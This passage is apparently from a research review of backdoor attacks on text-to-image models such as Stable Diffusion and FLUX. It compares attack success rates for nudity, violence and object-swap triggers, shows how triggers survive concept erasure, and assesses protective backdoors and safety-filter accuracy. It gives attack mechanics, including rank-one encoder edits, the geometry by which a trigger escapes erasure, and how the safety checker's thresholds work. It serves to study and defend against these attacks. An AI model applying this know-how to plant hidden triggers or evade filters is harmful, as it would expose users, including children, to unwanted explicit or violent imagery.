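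The same paper does report matching curves for another experiment. Briglia and colleagues built a backdoor that made LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, two models that answer questions about pictures, identify other cars as BMWs. At k = 1, it succeeded 59.9% of the time on LLaVA and 0.65% on Qwen3-VL. At k = 4, the rates were 0% on LLaVA and 100% on Qwen3-VL, although Qwen3-VL's text had become incoherent by then. Which model looks more vulnerable therefore depends on the strength.

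### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Using the same k everywhere would not be enough, because k is measured in units that depend on the encoder. One correction is to express the shift as a share of the typical length of the representation:

r = k · ‖m_A − m_B‖ / average of ‖φ(x)‖

φ(x) is the layer's normal output for a prompt x. Suppose this output typically has length 10 in two encoders, but the two averages are 2 apart in the first encoder and 0.25 apart in the second. With k = 1, the backdoor shifts the output by 20% of its length in the first encoder and 2.5% in the second, so the second would need k = 8 to match the first. This matters for Stable Diffusion 2.1 because its CLIP encoder differs from those in the newer models. Briglia and colleagues do not report these lengths.

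Even an equal relative shift can affect the models unequally, since each denoiser uses the encodings differently. A more useful comparison would hold the damage to the picture constant. Researchers could find the strength at which each model's triggered images still contain, say, 80% of everything else in the prompt, and compare attack success rates at those strengths. They could measure how much is kept with BackdoorDM's preservation rate. An attacker who wants to add nudity to the user's scene must also balance success against preservation, so this comparison would be closer to the actual threat. Publishing the whole curve of success against preservation would avoid having to agree on 80%.

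Briglia and colleagues placed the steering vector at the same late layer in every CLIP encoder, partly because the encoders all run on the same code file. But in CLIP-G, prompts with and without the target were easiest to tell apart slightly before the last layer, so that choice of layer may have suited some models better than others.

The experiment also doesn't measure how often the clean models produce nudity or violence when a prompt openly requests it in the same scenes. For FLUX.1, 18.1% at k = 1 would be a fairly strong result if the clean model drew nudity in only 30% of images when plainly asked, but a weak one if it did so in 95%.

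### Training images and the version of FLUX

Filtering of the training data may have shifted individual rates, but it is unlikely to explain the order of the models. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 removed explicit images before training, which limits what a tampered encoder can make the model draw. But a nudity filter leaves most violent pictures in place, so if filtering were the main reason for the order, the order for violence should look different. On COCO captions, the rates for violence were 27.0%, 52.4% and 91.4%, close to the 19.3%, 46.9% and 90.5% for nudity and in the same order. The results at k = 8 also show that FLUX.1 can draw images that InstructBLIP counts as nudity, so a filter can't have removed that ability.

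It is also unclear which FLUX model the results describe. FLUX.1 comes in several versions that were trained further in different ways. Briglia and colleagues write only "FLUX-1" and cite the paper on FLUX.1 Kontext, a version that edits images as well as generating them. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025) tested nudity backdoors in FLUX.1 [dev], but it counts exposed body parts after an attempt to erase nudity from the model, so its numbers don't show how the versions compare.

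### Which encoders an attacker has to alter

If a model has several text encoders, a clean one might counteract an altered one. Chen and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which has three. They used the teacher-and-student method of Struppek and colleagues to train a backdoor into each encoder separately, then generated images with all seven possible combinations of altered and clean encoders.

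They used four kinds of target. One replaced the whole scene with a fixed description, and the others changed an object, a style or an action. They trained classifiers to judge objects and styles, and used a model that answers questions about pictures to judge scenes and actions. The next table shows the smallest set of encoders that matched the success of altering all three encoders. It also gives the results for MELT, a version of the attack that trains only small low-rank adapters on those encoders.

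| Target | Encoders needed | ASR, all three encoders fully retrained | ASR with MELT | Share of encoder parameters that MELT trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | CLIP-L, CLIP-G and T5-XXL | 97.8% | 99% | 0.20% |
| Object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% | 0.11% |
| Style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 100% | 100% | 0.14% |
| Action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 77% | 0.14% |

The attack on the whole scene succeeded 70% of the time when only the two CLIP encoders were altered. It probably failed in the other cases because the clean T5 encoder still passes on the user's real prompt, so the denoiser receives two conflicting descriptions. An attacker can turn a dog into something else by altering only CLIP-G, even though the other two encoders are clean. Actions were the hardest target, and altering T5 as well did not help. Chen and colleagues think the relations between figures depend partly on the denoiser.

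Training the adapters instead of the full encoders barely reduced attack success or image quality. FID on clean prompts was 24.46 for the clean model and between 24.29 and 25.01 with MELT. The largest set of adapters had 11.4 million parameters, compared with about 5.6 billion in the three encoders together.

None of the targets was nudity. One of the five scenes was a soldier fighting in a war, but the results give only the average for all five. That average was 99%, so the war scene succeeded at least about 95% of the time, even if the other four never failed. The judge also only had to find a soldier fighting, not visible injury. We can only guess from harmless targets how backdoors for nudity or violence would perform. A backdoor that adds nudity to the user's scene is more like the style and object attacks than like replacing the whole scene, so altering one or both CLIP encoders might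 be enough. Violence between people might behave more like an action and succeed less often.

These results also weaken the case for T5 as the amplifier, because three of the four kinds of attack reached their full success in Stable Diffusion 3 without it.

### One object swap on five models

TWIST, the attack by Li and colleagues, covers more models. It changes a single weight matrix E in the text encoder by adding the product of two vectors, u and v:

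E′ = E + u vᵀ

For an input x, the altered layer computes

E′x = Ex + (v · x) u

The attack sets v so that v · x is large when x comes from the trigger and close to zero otherwise. The vector u then pushes the encoding towards the target. In effect, u is a steering vector scaled continuously by v · x, and this scaling is stored in ordinary weights. Calculating the change took 25 seconds and required no training data.

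The average ASR of 91% in the paper's abstract is for Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. It covers four swaps of one object for another, with rates from 84.6% to 97.2%. Li and colleagues compared models using a single swap, from dogs to cats. The ASR was 100% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, 98% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, and 95% on FLUX.1, where they altered only T5.

The success rates of the five models differ by only five points, which is too little to rank them. Elsewhere in the paper, the rate for the same swap on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 93.0% instead of 100%, a seven-point difference on a single model. The effect on clean images varied more between models, with FID rising by about 3.3 on FLUX.1 and by at most 1.1 on the others. Li and colleagues acknowledge a moderate loss of quality on FLUX.1.

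Attacking T5 alone was enough on FLUX.1, whereas attacking CLIP-G alone was enough on Stable Diffusion 3, probably because the two models use their encoders differently. According to Li and colleagues, CLIP gives FLUX.1 one overall summary of the prompt, and T5 gives it the detailed sequence. The best encoder to attack therefore depends on the model's design as well as on the target, and the number of encoders is a poor guide to how safe a model is.

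Li and colleagues also tested the backdoor with ten user-added adapters, downloaded from the sharing site Civitai. The average ASR was 88% with the five adapters unrelated to the swap and 64% with the five trained on dogs, one of which disabled the backdoor completely. A rate measured on the unmodified model can therefore overstate how often the backdoor would work on a customised one.

The paper includes one backdoor designed to produce nudity when a prompt contains a common adjective, but it shows only censored sample images and gives no success rate.

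### The same attacks in two papers

Li et al. and Chen et al. each reran older attacks on more than one model, with an object as the target. Their results, in percent, show how much the ranking of models depends on the attack and on who runs it. Li et al. used the plain word "dog" as the trigger, while Chen et al. replaced one letter of that word with a look-alike character.

| Attack | SD 1.5 (Li) | SD 2.1 (Li) | SDXL (Li) | SD 1.5 (Chen) | SDXL (Chen) |
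|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | 91 | 0 | 79 | 99 | 98 |
| Personalisation | 100 | 96 | 50 | 92 | 6 |
| EvilEdit | 0 | 0 | 13 | 100 | 46 |
| TWIST | 100 | 98 | 98 | – | – |
| MELT | – | – | – | 100 | 100 |

EvilEdit never worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in one paper and always worked in the other. The different triggers may partly explain this, because overwriting the established meaning of "dog" is harder than giving a meaning to an odd spelling. Each group also ran other people's attacks as baselines for its own, so it had less reason to tune them carefully.

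A 0% success rate in such a table is weak evidence that a model resists backdoors. The older attack, Rickrolling the Artist, did not transfer to Stable Diffusion 2.1, at least as Li and colleagues ran it, and succeeded 0% of the time. TWIST altered the same text encoder and succeeded 98% of the time, so the encoder can evidently carry a backdoor. Likewise, a low rate for Briglia and colleagues' attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1 does not show that the model would resist a different attack that targets nudity.

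### Newer models

No backdoor test of FLUX.2 or Qwen-Image, two newer families of image generators, appears to have been published by early October 2026, whether the target is nudity, violence or anything else. Even recent work on defences uses older models. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (September 2026) covers five attacks, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each. Its main experiments include Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and a further experiment uses Stable Diffusion 3.5.

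*Token by Token, Compromised* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) used FLUX.2 only to make poisoned training images. The attack was on autoregressive models, which generate an image as a sequence of tokens, each predicted from the ones before it, and can then continue with text. The trigger makes the model generate an image of the target, and that image then leads it to write a matching message. Poisoning 1% of the training samples gave an average success rate of 63.1% on the model Janus-Pro. On another model, LIQUID, altering the weights directly made the image and text promote the target together in 55% of cases. The targets were company logos, political symbols and smoking, so these rates can't be compared with those for nudity on FLUX.1.

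Newer diffusion models often use larger language models as text encoders. HiDream-I1, for example, includes a version of Llama. In a separate experiment, Briglia and colleagues' backdoor made Qwen3-VL, a language model of this general kind, refuse every triggered question about a picture. The backdoor could therefore plausibly work on image generators with such encoders, but no one has measured how often it would make them produce nudity or violence.

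## Does erasing nudity from a model also disable a hidden trigger for it?

Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that the model no longer generates a chosen concept, such as nudity. If it removed the ability to draw nudity altogether, it would also disable any backdoor with that target, and nobody would need to find the trigger. Current methods usually only block prompts that lead to nudity, so a trigger built in beforehand can still produce it. In the main experiment on this question, the most persistent kind of backdoor survived all six erasure methods, but its remaining effect ranged from very large to small.

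### Blocking a word or removing an ability

Erasure can change how a model handles the word "naked", so that a prompt that used to produce a nude figure now produces a clothed one. The denoiser may still be able to draw the nude figure from some other input. Removing that ability would require changing the denoiser so that no input produces such an image. This is hard to do without side effects, because the model uses many of the same internal features to draw related pictures, such as swimmers or classical statues.

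*Erased but Not Forgotten*, a 2026 study by Braun, Grebe and colleagues, tests three standard erasure methods (ESD, UCE and MACE) and three designed to be more robust (RECE, Receler and AdvUnlearn).

ESD reverses the guidance that normally pulls an image towards the prompt. For a prompt c that names the concept, it trains the denoiser to give the estimate

y = ε(∅) − μ · (ε(c) − ε(∅))

where ε is the original denoiser's estimate, ∅ is the empty prompt and μ sets the strength. Naming nudity then pushes the picture away from it.

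UCE edits the cross-attention matrices with a closed-form formula, much as the EvilEdit attack does. The edit makes the model process the erased word like a harmless one and leaves a list of other words unchanged. MACE removes traces of the concept from the surrounding words in the prompt, then trains low-rank adapters to suppress the model's attention to the concept in the parts of the image where it appears.

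Unusual prompts can bring back concepts erased this way, so the robust methods look for such inputs and block them. RECE alternates between applying UCE's edit and calculating the embedding that best recovers the erased concept. Receler finds such inputs through repeated small adjustments and adds small erasing modules to the U-Net. AdvUnlearn runs a similar search but retrains the text encoder.

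A short calculation shows how a trigger can escape an edit like UCE's. Suppose an attacker has altered a matrix W so that the trigger's embedding t gives the same output v as the embedding c of "naked". The defender now wants c to give a harmless output a. The smallest change to the matrix that achieves this is

W′ = W + (a − v) cᵀ / ‖c‖²

For the trigger, the new output is

W′t = v + (a − v) · (c · t) / ‖c‖²

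If the two embeddings are at right angles, c · t is zero and the trigger still gives v, the output for nudity. RECE searches for other embeddings that give v, so it may find the trigger's direction and block it, but only if the backdoor is in the matrices that RECE examines.

### A trigger planted before the erasure

In the scenario of *Erased but Not Forgotten*, an attacker ties a trigger to nudity in a model and releases it. A third party who doesn't know about the trigger then erases nudity from the model and shares the supposedly safe version. The attacker wants the trigger to keep working in that version.

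The researchers planted the trigger in Stable Diffusion 1.4 in four ways. The first changed only the training data, mismatching images and captions in 1% of a fine-tuning set. The second changed the text encoder using Struppek and colleagues' method, and the third changed the cross-attention matrices, as EvilEdit does. The fourth, which the researchers developed themselves, makes small changes across all layers of the U-Net so that the denoiser responds to the trigger as a clean copy would respond to the target.

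They then erased nudity with each of the six methods. To generate test images, they put the trigger at the start of each of the 931 prompts that the I2P collection classes as sexual. They counted exposed body parts in the images with NudeNet, using a threshold of 0.6. The baseline was a clean model that had undergone the same erasure.

| Erasure method | Clean model | Backdoor from poisoned data | Backdoor in text encoder | Backdoor in cross-attention | Backdoor across the U-Net |
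|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 83 | 262 | 137 | 484 | 897 |
| ESD | 197 | 126 | 218 | 765 | 820 |
| MACE | 45 | 54 | 107 | 43 | 315 |
| RECE | 52 | 333 | 92 | 52 | 819 |
| Receler | 34 | 156 | 7 | 29 | 131 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18 | 2 | 63 | 38 | 38 |

These are detection counts, not attack success rates. The paper's headline figure of "up to 16x" comes from RECE, where the count rose from 52 to 819. Its "6x" figure for an attacker who supplies only data also comes from RECE, where poisoned data raised the count from 52 to 333. Averaged over the six methods, the count rose from 72 to 503 (about sevenfold) with the U-Net backdoor and to 156 (roughly double) with poisoned data.

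How many times a backdoor multiplies the number of nudity detections depends heavily on the baseline, which is the clean model's count after erasure. With the U-Net backdoor, UCE had the most detections, 897, but this was only an elevenfold increase because its baseline was higher. With AdvUnlearn, the same backdoor roughly doubled the count, from 18 to 38 over 931 prompts, which is still fewer than the clean model produced after erasure with UCE, ESD, MACE or RECE. AdvUnlearn's highest count was 63, with the backdoor in the text encoder. For nudity on this model, a defender who used AdvUnlearn would therefore have removed most of the danger without knowing that a backdoor existed. However, AdvUnlearn took up to seven hours, compared with about 30 seconds for UCE.

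The larger increases are harder to interpret because the study leaves out two measurements. It doesn't report a count for the original model before erasure, so 819 detections could mean that the trigger restored all of the model's former ability to produce nudity or only part of it. It also doesn't report nudity counts for the backdoored models without the trigger. The prompts are sexual, so a backdoor that made the erasure less thorough would have raised the count even without the trigger. Results for celebrities suggest that this explains only a small part of the increase. After RECE erased a celebrity from a model with the U-Net backdoor, the celebrity's name still produced their likeness in 8.8% of images, while the trigger produced it in 79.7%.

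Some counts fell, for example from 197 to 126 when poisoned data came before ESD. The researchers call this surprising but do not explain it. They report no margins of error, and a small change, such as MACE's from 45 to 54, may be due to chance.

### Why the location of the trigger matters

A text-encoder backdoor works only if the denoiser still draws the target from its usual embedding. If erasure stops the denoiser from doing this, the trigger fails along with the ordinary word for the target. In the celebrity tests, the text-encoder backdoor succeeded less than 10% of the time after each of the five methods that change the denoiser, but 44% of the time after AdvUnlearn, which changes the encoder.

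The cross-attention backdoor shows a similar pattern. It raised the nudity count from 83 to 484 after UCE, which edits the same matrices as the backdoor. RECE edits these matrices too, but the count stayed at 52, apparently because RECE's search found the altered connection. The search did not stop the U-Net backdoor, which also acts through layers outside cross-attention.

Erasing nudity from the denoiser might also weaken Briglia and colleagues' steering-vector backdoor, which acts inside the text encoder too. But at high strength, that backdoor may push the encoding so far from those of normal prompts about nudity that the erasure has little effect. *Erased but Not Forgotten* includes no backdoor of this kind and no tests with violence as the target.

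### Celebrities, objects and other models

Triggers for people and objects often survived erasure as well. The researchers tested ten celebrities and judged the images with a classifier that recognises famous faces. With the U-Net backdoor, the trigger brought back the erased person in 82.5% of images after UCE, the highest rate, and 19.0% after Receler, the lowest. For everyday objects such as birds and ships, the rates ranged from 34.9% after Receler to 94.4% after RECE and averaged 71.6%. The object classifier had only ten possible answers, so chance alone would give about 10%. Backdoors planted through poisoned data, without access to the weights, reached 80.2% for celebrities and 92.7% for objects, both after RECE.

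AdvUnlearn resisted the backdoors much less well for celebrities and objects than for nudity. The U-Net backdoor succeeded in 57.1% of celebrity images and 61.6% of object images, and the text-encoder backdoor in 82.8% of object images. AdvUnlearn's good result for nudity is therefore weak evidence that it removes triggers in general. Receler was the most resistant to the U-Net backdoor in these two tests, but it also damaged the model, reducing the share of other celebrities drawn recognisably from 91.6% to 67.4% even without a backdoor.

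A developer who stops erasing as soon as plain prompts fail, which is the usual test, can also leave more of the backdoor in place than further erasure would. When Receler had stopped the model from drawing a celebrity by name, the trigger still worked about half the time. Further erasure weakened the trigger, but it also reduced the model's ability to draw other celebrities.

The researchers repeated only the celebrity test on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and could not get MACE, Receler or AdvUnlearn to work on it. The U-Net backdoor succeeded 86.8% of the time after UCE, 71.3% after ESD and 91.2% after RECE, while the text-encoder backdoor's success rate never exceeded 1%. The poisoned models sometimes showed signs of tampering. After ESD, the celebrity's own name still produced the celebrity in 56% of images from the model with the altered text encoder, compared with 13% from the clean model.

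For nudity on FLUX.1 [dev], the researchers used the same 931 prompts. They adapted only ESD and UCE because erasure methods for this type of model are less developed, and they did not test data poisoning on this model. The numbers are again NudeNet detections.

| Erasure method | Clean FLUX | Backdoor in text encoder | Backdoor in cross-attention layers | Backdoor across the denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
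| ESD | 275 | 287 | 377 | 761 |
| UCE | 245 | 252 | 354 | 702 |

The most persistent backdoor nearly tripled the count of nudity detections on FLUX. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it raised the count elevenfold after UCE. FLUX is still not much safer, because the triggered counts were similar on both models. Much of the difference between the multiples comes from the clean FLUX model, which kept more of its nudity after erasure. After UCE, the clean FLUX model had 245 detections, compared with 83 for clean Stable Diffusion 1.4.

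### Remedies and a test for erasure methods

The researchers found ways to detect some of these backdoors but did not develop an erasure method that removes them. When they compared the we"statistics" of each backdoored model with those of a clean reference model, the cross-attention edit stood out clearly, but the other weight changes were harder to spot. They also tested T2IShield, a detector that monitors the model's internal activity while it processes a prompt, on the U-Net backdoor for celebrities. It scored the triggered prompt as more suspicious in about 90% of random pairs of one triggered and one clean prompt.

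They recommend their attack as a stress test for erasure methods. A developer can plant a trigger in a model, erase the concept and check whether the trigger still produces it. If it does, the method has blocked some routes to the concept without removing it. The nudity results show why such a test needs triggers in several places. AdvUnlearn would have passed easily against a trigger planted through poisoned data, with only two detections of nudity left after erasure, but a trigger planted in the text encoder left more than three times as many.

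All six methods use text to define what to erase. Other safety training uses the images themselves or people's preferences between images, and might block nudity whatever the prompt. *Erased but Not Forgotten* leaves such methods to future work. The researchers expect the effectiveness of these methods to depend on how many of the possible routes to a harmful image the training covers, so a trigger might still work through a route that isn't covered.

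The attacker also has to add the backdoor before the erasure, so a company that erases nudity from a verified clean model and controls every later copy is not exposed to this attack. Anyone who downloads an already erased model from a stranger faces a wider risk, because the stranger could have added a backdoor before the erasure or retrained the model afterwards.

### Backdoors that block explicit images

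A backdoor can also serve as protection if explicit words are the trigger and a harmless picture is the target. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies this to textual inversion, which personalises a model by adding a new "word" for a person or thing to the text encoder's vocabulary. People share these words as small files, and anyone can combine one with other words in a prompt, including "naked". Erasing nudity from a model would not help the person who publishes the file, since users can load it into an unmodified model.

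The publisher can instead train the new word to behave normally in most prompts but produce an unrelated picture, such as a red teapot, when it appears next to a censored word. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested four cases on Stable Diffusion 1.4, covering deception, sexual content, illegal activity and shocking content. People inspected the images, and the protection rate was the share that did not show what the censored prompt asked for. It was 99% to 100% with the backdoored words and 2% to 23% with ordinary ones. The teapot did not have to appear for an image to count as a success, so a picture of a clothed person also counted.

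Random changes to the learned word lowered the rate to about 93% at worst, and large changes also kept the word from depicting its subject well. The greater weakness is that the publisher has to list each censored word, and one learned word can hold few extra associations. A list of three terms still gave 99% protection, but the replacement pictures began to blend, with an alarm clock taking on the shape of the teapot. Wu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that later work censor whole groups of synonyms.

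In *Buster*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a prompt's meaning as the trigger. They retrained the text encoder to give explicit prompts the embedding of "A photo of a cute cat" and leave the embeddings of harmless prompts unchanged. This extends Struppek and colleagues' experiment, which made particular words for nudity lose their effect. To cover more than the prompts they had collected, Zhao, Chen and colleagues generated further training examples by repeatedly moving random text representations closer to those of known explicit prompts. They also added pairs of similar sentences with opposite implications, such as a ban on running naked in a park and a description of someone doing it.

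Zhao and colleagues measured how much Buster reduced the number of flagged images compared with unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. On sexual prompts from I2P, Buster's reduction was 92.1% with NudeNet as the judge and 95.4% with Q16, compared with 88.6% and 75.0% for ESD. On violent prompts, Buster's reduction was 93.6%. It also scored 100% on a set of prompts from the website 4chan, but this result is weaker evidence. Nearly all the competing methods' scores there are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that the unprotected model produced only about seven flagged images.

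The training and test prompts in these experiments came from the same collections. On a separate set with 33 prompts per category, the reduction was 87.9% for sexual prompts and 81.8% for violent ones. Four existing methods for writing prompts that get past filters had little effect, with reductions between 92.5% and 95.6%. Buster also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL. On SDXL, the reduction was 88.7%, although the researchers changed only one of the model's two text encoders.

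The protection makes images match harmless prompts less closely, especially when those prompts resemble explicit ones. With Buster, the CLIP score fell by about 2% on everyday captions but by about 8% on 4chan prompts that ChatGPT had rewritten without explicit content. Chen and Zhu attribute damage from text-encoder backdoors to a distortion centred on the target. They did not test Buster, but by their account harmless prompts about cats would also need checking.

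Buster also works only if the user keeps its encoder. Zhao and colleagues assume a user who can switch off filters but lacks the computing power to retrain the model. Such a user could put the original encoder back, because OpenAI's standard CLIP encoder, which the researchers used for their unprotected baseline, is publicly available. Buster also responds to explicit meaning, so it might not detect an attacker's meaningless trigger that acts in the denoiser.

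There is little later evidence on these protective backdoors. In *THEMIS*, presented at the security conference NDSS, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report successful tests of a further version of their censorship method on Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion. These results come from the same group, and no independent test of Buster appears to have been published by early October 2026.

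## What do the safety filters shipped with these models catch?

A safety filter inspects the prompt or the finished image and, unlike concept erasure, doesn't change the model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes with an image checker that runs by default, but it checks only for sexual content, not violence. FLUX's developer supplies filters, and the licence calls for a filter or human review, but whoever deploys the model has to set this up. A prompt filter does little against a backdoor because the prompt looks harmless. An image checker can stop many triggered images if it covers the right kind of content and comes from a trusted source.

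### What comes with each model

| Model | Training images | Filter on prompts or images | What the deployer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Web images from LAION | Image checker, on by default | Leave it on |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (base) | Filtered for explicit images | None in the repository | Add one |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Filtered for explicit images in version 3 | Unconfirmed | Look for one in the files |
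| FLUX.1 [dev] | Filtered, at least for the Krea version | Supplied in a code repository | Install a filter or review the images |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | Known child abuse images removed | Prompt and image filters in the repository | Make sure a filter runs, or review the images |

The official repository for Stable Diffusion 1.4, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, has a separate folder for the safety checker, with a 1.22-gigabyte weights file. Esser's code change, *Merge branch 'add_safety_checker'*, made the image generation script load the checker automatically. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) report in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that the checker was added to the code only three days before the model's public release. DeepInfra's copy of the model card, *Stable Diffusion v1-4*, describes the model as intended for use with the checker.

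Stable Diffusion 2.1's developers filtered its training data with a detector that estimates how likely each image is to be unsafe. They set the cut-off at 0.1, which the model card reproduced in Microsoft's *Stable Diffusion 2.1* calls conservative. A cut-off that low removes many doubtful images along with the explicit ones. The file list of Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1-base* has folders for the text encoder, U-Net and image decoder, but none for a safety checker.

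There is less evidence about Stable Diffusion 3.5. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 removed explicit images before training, but this doesn't show whether version 3.5 comes with an image checker. Anyone who deploys it would be safer assuming it has none until they find one among the files.

Black Forest Labs, which develops FLUX, relies more on its licences. The model card Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]* includes sample code that generates a picture and saves it with no filtering step. The card prohibits uses such as creating non-consensual nudity but does not mention a filter. According to the card for a later version made for photographic images, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the company filtered the pretraining images for several kinds of explicit and unlawful content. It then fine-tuned the model to make sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images harder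 to produce. The code repository contains filters, and the licence requires deployers to use filters or review images by hand. The company says it may contact known deployers at random to check this. The sample code on this card has no filtering step either.

For the newer generation, the repository described in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* includes filters that check both prompts and images for explicit content and intellectual property infringement. The licence again requires filters or manual review. Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 [schnell], however, under Apache 2.0, a general open-source licence that requires neither. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) found no published training data for FLUX.2, so outsiders can't check what the company removed from it.

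Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* require a company either to maintain filters against "unlawful or infringing content" or to review images for such content before distributing them. Nude pictures of invented adults and bloody battle scenes are lawful in many places, so the company with the children's colouring-book app could meet this requirement and still show such pictures to children.

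The terms also require licensees to follow applicable law. In the European Union, this will include a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery from 2 December 2026. The ban does not apply yet, so no court has decided whether a provider would break it if an unknown backdoor produced such images.

A hosted service can run its filters without any action by the customer. NVIDIA's *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*, which reproduces another Black Forest Labs card, describes how the company's own service filters prompts, uploaded images and generated images. Customers cannot switch off the filters for child abuse and non-consensual intimate images. They can adjust others, including the one for gore, so protection from violent images depends on each customer's settings.

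### How the Stable Diffusion checker decides

The checker compares the finished picture with a fixed list of concepts. It first uses CLIP's image encoder to turn the picture into an embedding e. It also stores 17 embeddings, c₁ to c₁₇, which CLIP's text encoder produced from words or phrases for sensitive concepts. Because CLIP places pictures near matching texts, an explicit picture should be close to at least one of them. The checker blacks out the picture if, for any concept i,

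cos(e, cᵢ) > τᵢ − δ

Here cos is the cosine similarity and τᵢ is the threshold for that concept. The adjustment δ is normally zero, but it becomes positive when the picture is close to one of three further "special care" concepts, which lowers all 17 thresholds.

Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.19 to a concept whose threshold is 0.20. The picture passes. If it is also close to a special care concept and δ is 0.02, the threshold falls to 0.18 and the checker blocks the picture. These numbers are invented, but Rando and colleagues found this rule in the code.

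The developers published the embeddings but not the words behind them. According to the model card, this makes the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they also wanted to spare users from reading explicit terms. The researchers recovered the words anyway by computing embeddings for a long list of candidates and looking for matches. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found very close matches for the other two. All 17 were sexual, and the three special care concepts all referred to children.

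None of the safety checker's concepts covered violence or gore. In experiments, the checker did not block such images, even when they showed children. It therefore offers essentially no protection against a backdoor that targets violence, except when an image's CLIP embedding is also close to that of a sexual concept.

The checker also blocks harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for a well-known politician jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 images, none of them explicit. When they replaced the politician with other people, it blocked none. Schramowski (2023) didn't use the checker in the *Safe Latent Diffusion* experiments because of its high false-positive rate, but considered it suitable for warning users and withholding images. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* doesn't report how accurate the checker is. Its entries for test data,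 metrics and results contain only "More information needed".

### Before, during and after generation

What a filter can detect in a triggered image depends on where it is applied. Filtering the training data happens first and limits what the released model can draw, even if an attacker tampers with its text encoder. But it doesn't stop an attacker from retraining the denoiser in a copy of the model on explicit pictures.

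Strict filtering of training data may also leave a model with enough ability to generate nudity for a backdoor to exploit. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained on filtered data, yet in one of Briglia and colleagues' tests, their judge classified 68.0% of its triggered images as showing nudity.

Further training by the developer has a similar limit. Black Forest Labs (2026) describes several rounds of fine-tuning meant to suppress certain concepts. For FLUX.1 Krea, outside testers used text prompts to try to obtain child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images. These tests covered the company's own model before release, so they can't show how a copy behaves after someone has tampered with its text encoder. They also did not focus on ordinary adult nudity or gore.

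A prompt filter checks the user's request, which in a backdoor attack may be for a picture of a dog on a bench. Even a perfect prompt filter would let that request through, because nothing in its meaning is objectionable.

A filter can also act while the model is still generating the picture. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on the denoiser's noise estimate at step 5 of 50, using 1,400 unsafe and 1,400 ordinary prompts. The classifier stops generation when it detects unsafe content. Because the noise estimate reflects the emerging picture, the classifier can detect an explicit image even when the wording of the prompt hides the request.

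The same signal might reveal a backdoor in the text encoder, because the denoiser would receive an encoding close to that of an explicit prompt. Yang and colleagues did not test this. Their method also must read the suspect model's noise estimates. If the backdoor is in the denoiser, those estimates may differ from those the classifier was trained on.

An image checker runs on the finished picture before the user sees it, so it works without information about the trigger or the backdoor's location. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the checker has its own weights and stored embeddings, so tampering with the generator's text encoder doesn't change it. An independent image checker is therefore in the best position of these filters to catch a backdoor's output, although the model has to generate a picture even when the checker blocks it. The protection it gives depends on how many of the bad images it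 recognises.

### How accurate are current filters?

*Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web* (Muneer and Woo, 2025) compared five filters on images generated from human-written prompts. In the table, precision is the share of blocked images that were unsafe, and recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of unsafe images that the filter blocked.

| Filter | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
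|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety Filters" | 75.6% | 59.7% | 52.3% |
| Q16 | 70.8% | 49.1% | 73.0% |
| Q16 after further training | 88.7% | 77.7% | 83.2% |
| Multi-headed safety checker | 90.9% | 87.9% | 78.6% |
| Muneer and Woo's filter | 92.3% | 85.2% | 92.9% |

The first row appears to show results for the checker built into Stable Diffusion, although Muneer and Woo don't say so clearly. It caught 52% of the unsafe images. Its recall for nudity alone may be higher, because Muneer and Woo also count violence and racism as unsafe, and the built-in checker doesn't screen for either.

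Accuracy is a poor measure of these filters because most of the test images were safe. The three scores in each row together imply that roughly 28% to 33% were unsafe, so a filter that blocked nothing would have been right about 70% of the time, almost as often as Q16. Recall matters most for stopping a backdoor, though false alarms also matter to everyone else who uses the service.

The scores also imply that the first filter blocked about 15% of safe images and Muneer and Woo's filter about 8%. Suppose a service generates 10,000 images from everyday prompts and 0.8% of them show nudity, the rate for clean FLUX.1 on everyday captions. At these rates, the first filter would block 42 of the 80 nude images and about 1,460 harmless ones, so about 97% of the blocked images would be mistakes. An operator who receives complaints about these mistakes has a reason to loosen the filter or switch it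 off, which would also weaken or remove the protection against a backdoor.

Reported false-alarm rates vary widely. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which safety filtering and nudity detection had a false-positive rate of up to 99%, but this is a worst case and can't describe filters in general. The paper's method is meant to make mistakes less disruptive by changing only the part of the picture that looks harmful, so the user still gets an image. It first checks the prompt's embedding for harmful meanings. A backdoor in the denoiser could leave that embedding normal, so the method might find nothing to correct.

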